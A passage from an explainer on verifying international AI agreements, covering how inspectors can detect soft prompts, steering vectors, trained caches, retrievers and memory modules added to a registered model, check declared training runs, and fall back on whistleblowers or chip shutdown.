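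| In use | What the record must add | Result of re-running without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | The trained vectors and their positions | Mismatch |
| Trained cache | The keys and values for every layer | Mismatch |
| Steering vectors | The vectors, their layers and their strength | Mismatch |
| Retriever | The retrieved text, as part of the prompt | Mismatch |
| Memory Decoder | The memory's weights and the mixing weight α | Hidden states match, but some tokens may not |

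Inspectors should compare tokens as well as hidden states, as the last row shows. Memory Decoder acts only after the base model has finished, so a hash of the base model's hidden state would match even if most of the answer came from the memory.

These additions need not take up much space. The operator can store each file once and put its hash in every record that uses it.

A match with the file included shows that the registered model and the file together explain the output, but not where the file came from. For a cache, inspectors could ask for the text it represents and run the model on that text. If the resulting keys and values are the same, the cache is an ordinary one that needed no training. If they differ, the operator has to explain how the cache's values arose. If a steering vector was made by averaging activations, inspectors could recompute it from the original prompts. This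 test follows from Cankaya's results, but Cankaya does not propose it.

Inspectors could not tell from a reply whether a retriever had been trained. The retrieved text fully accounts for the reply, whether the operator chose that text with a trained network or by hand. To find out, inspectors would need the operator to declare the retriever as a separate model with its own fingerprint.

### Checking a declared training run

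Suppose the data centre changes its declaration to say that it trained the steering vectors itself. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check training by choosing two neighbouring checkpoints at random and rerunning the training steps between them. For steering vectors, the inspectors would need the frozen model, the vectors and optimiser state at the first checkpoint, the code, and the data for those steps. The checkpoints would be tiny, so the operator could save one after every step.

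Some of the supporting checks would need adapting. One looks for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints, and inspectors would have to apply it to the vectors because the base weights never change. Another requires the operator to use the training data in a verifiably random order. Baker and colleagues say this requirement is incompatible with training on data the model generates as it goes, as in reinforcement learning.

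Researchers also have less experience with repeating training exactly. Cankaya tested only inference and warns that software for backward passes can add numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can choose versions that don't. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments on whether these methods can expose false training records.

### If the checks are not good enough

Many of these tools are at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart expect the more effective mechanisms to take at least two years to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues analyse several possible agreements. According to the think tank IAPS, they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

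Interviews and whistleblower programmes are available sooner, and Baker and colleagues treat them as separate layers of verification. They could reveal an undeclared file that no instrument was set up to detect. But their value depends on how many people know about a violation, and one person can train a soft prompt without the hundreds of people that large AI projects tend to involve.

Article VII has a stricter fallback that covers prohibited activities such as large-scale training. If the agreement's technical body decides that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off. Doubt about whether a data centre was training a memory module with more than 10²³ FLOP could justify such a shutdown, though doubt about a small soft prompt hardly would.
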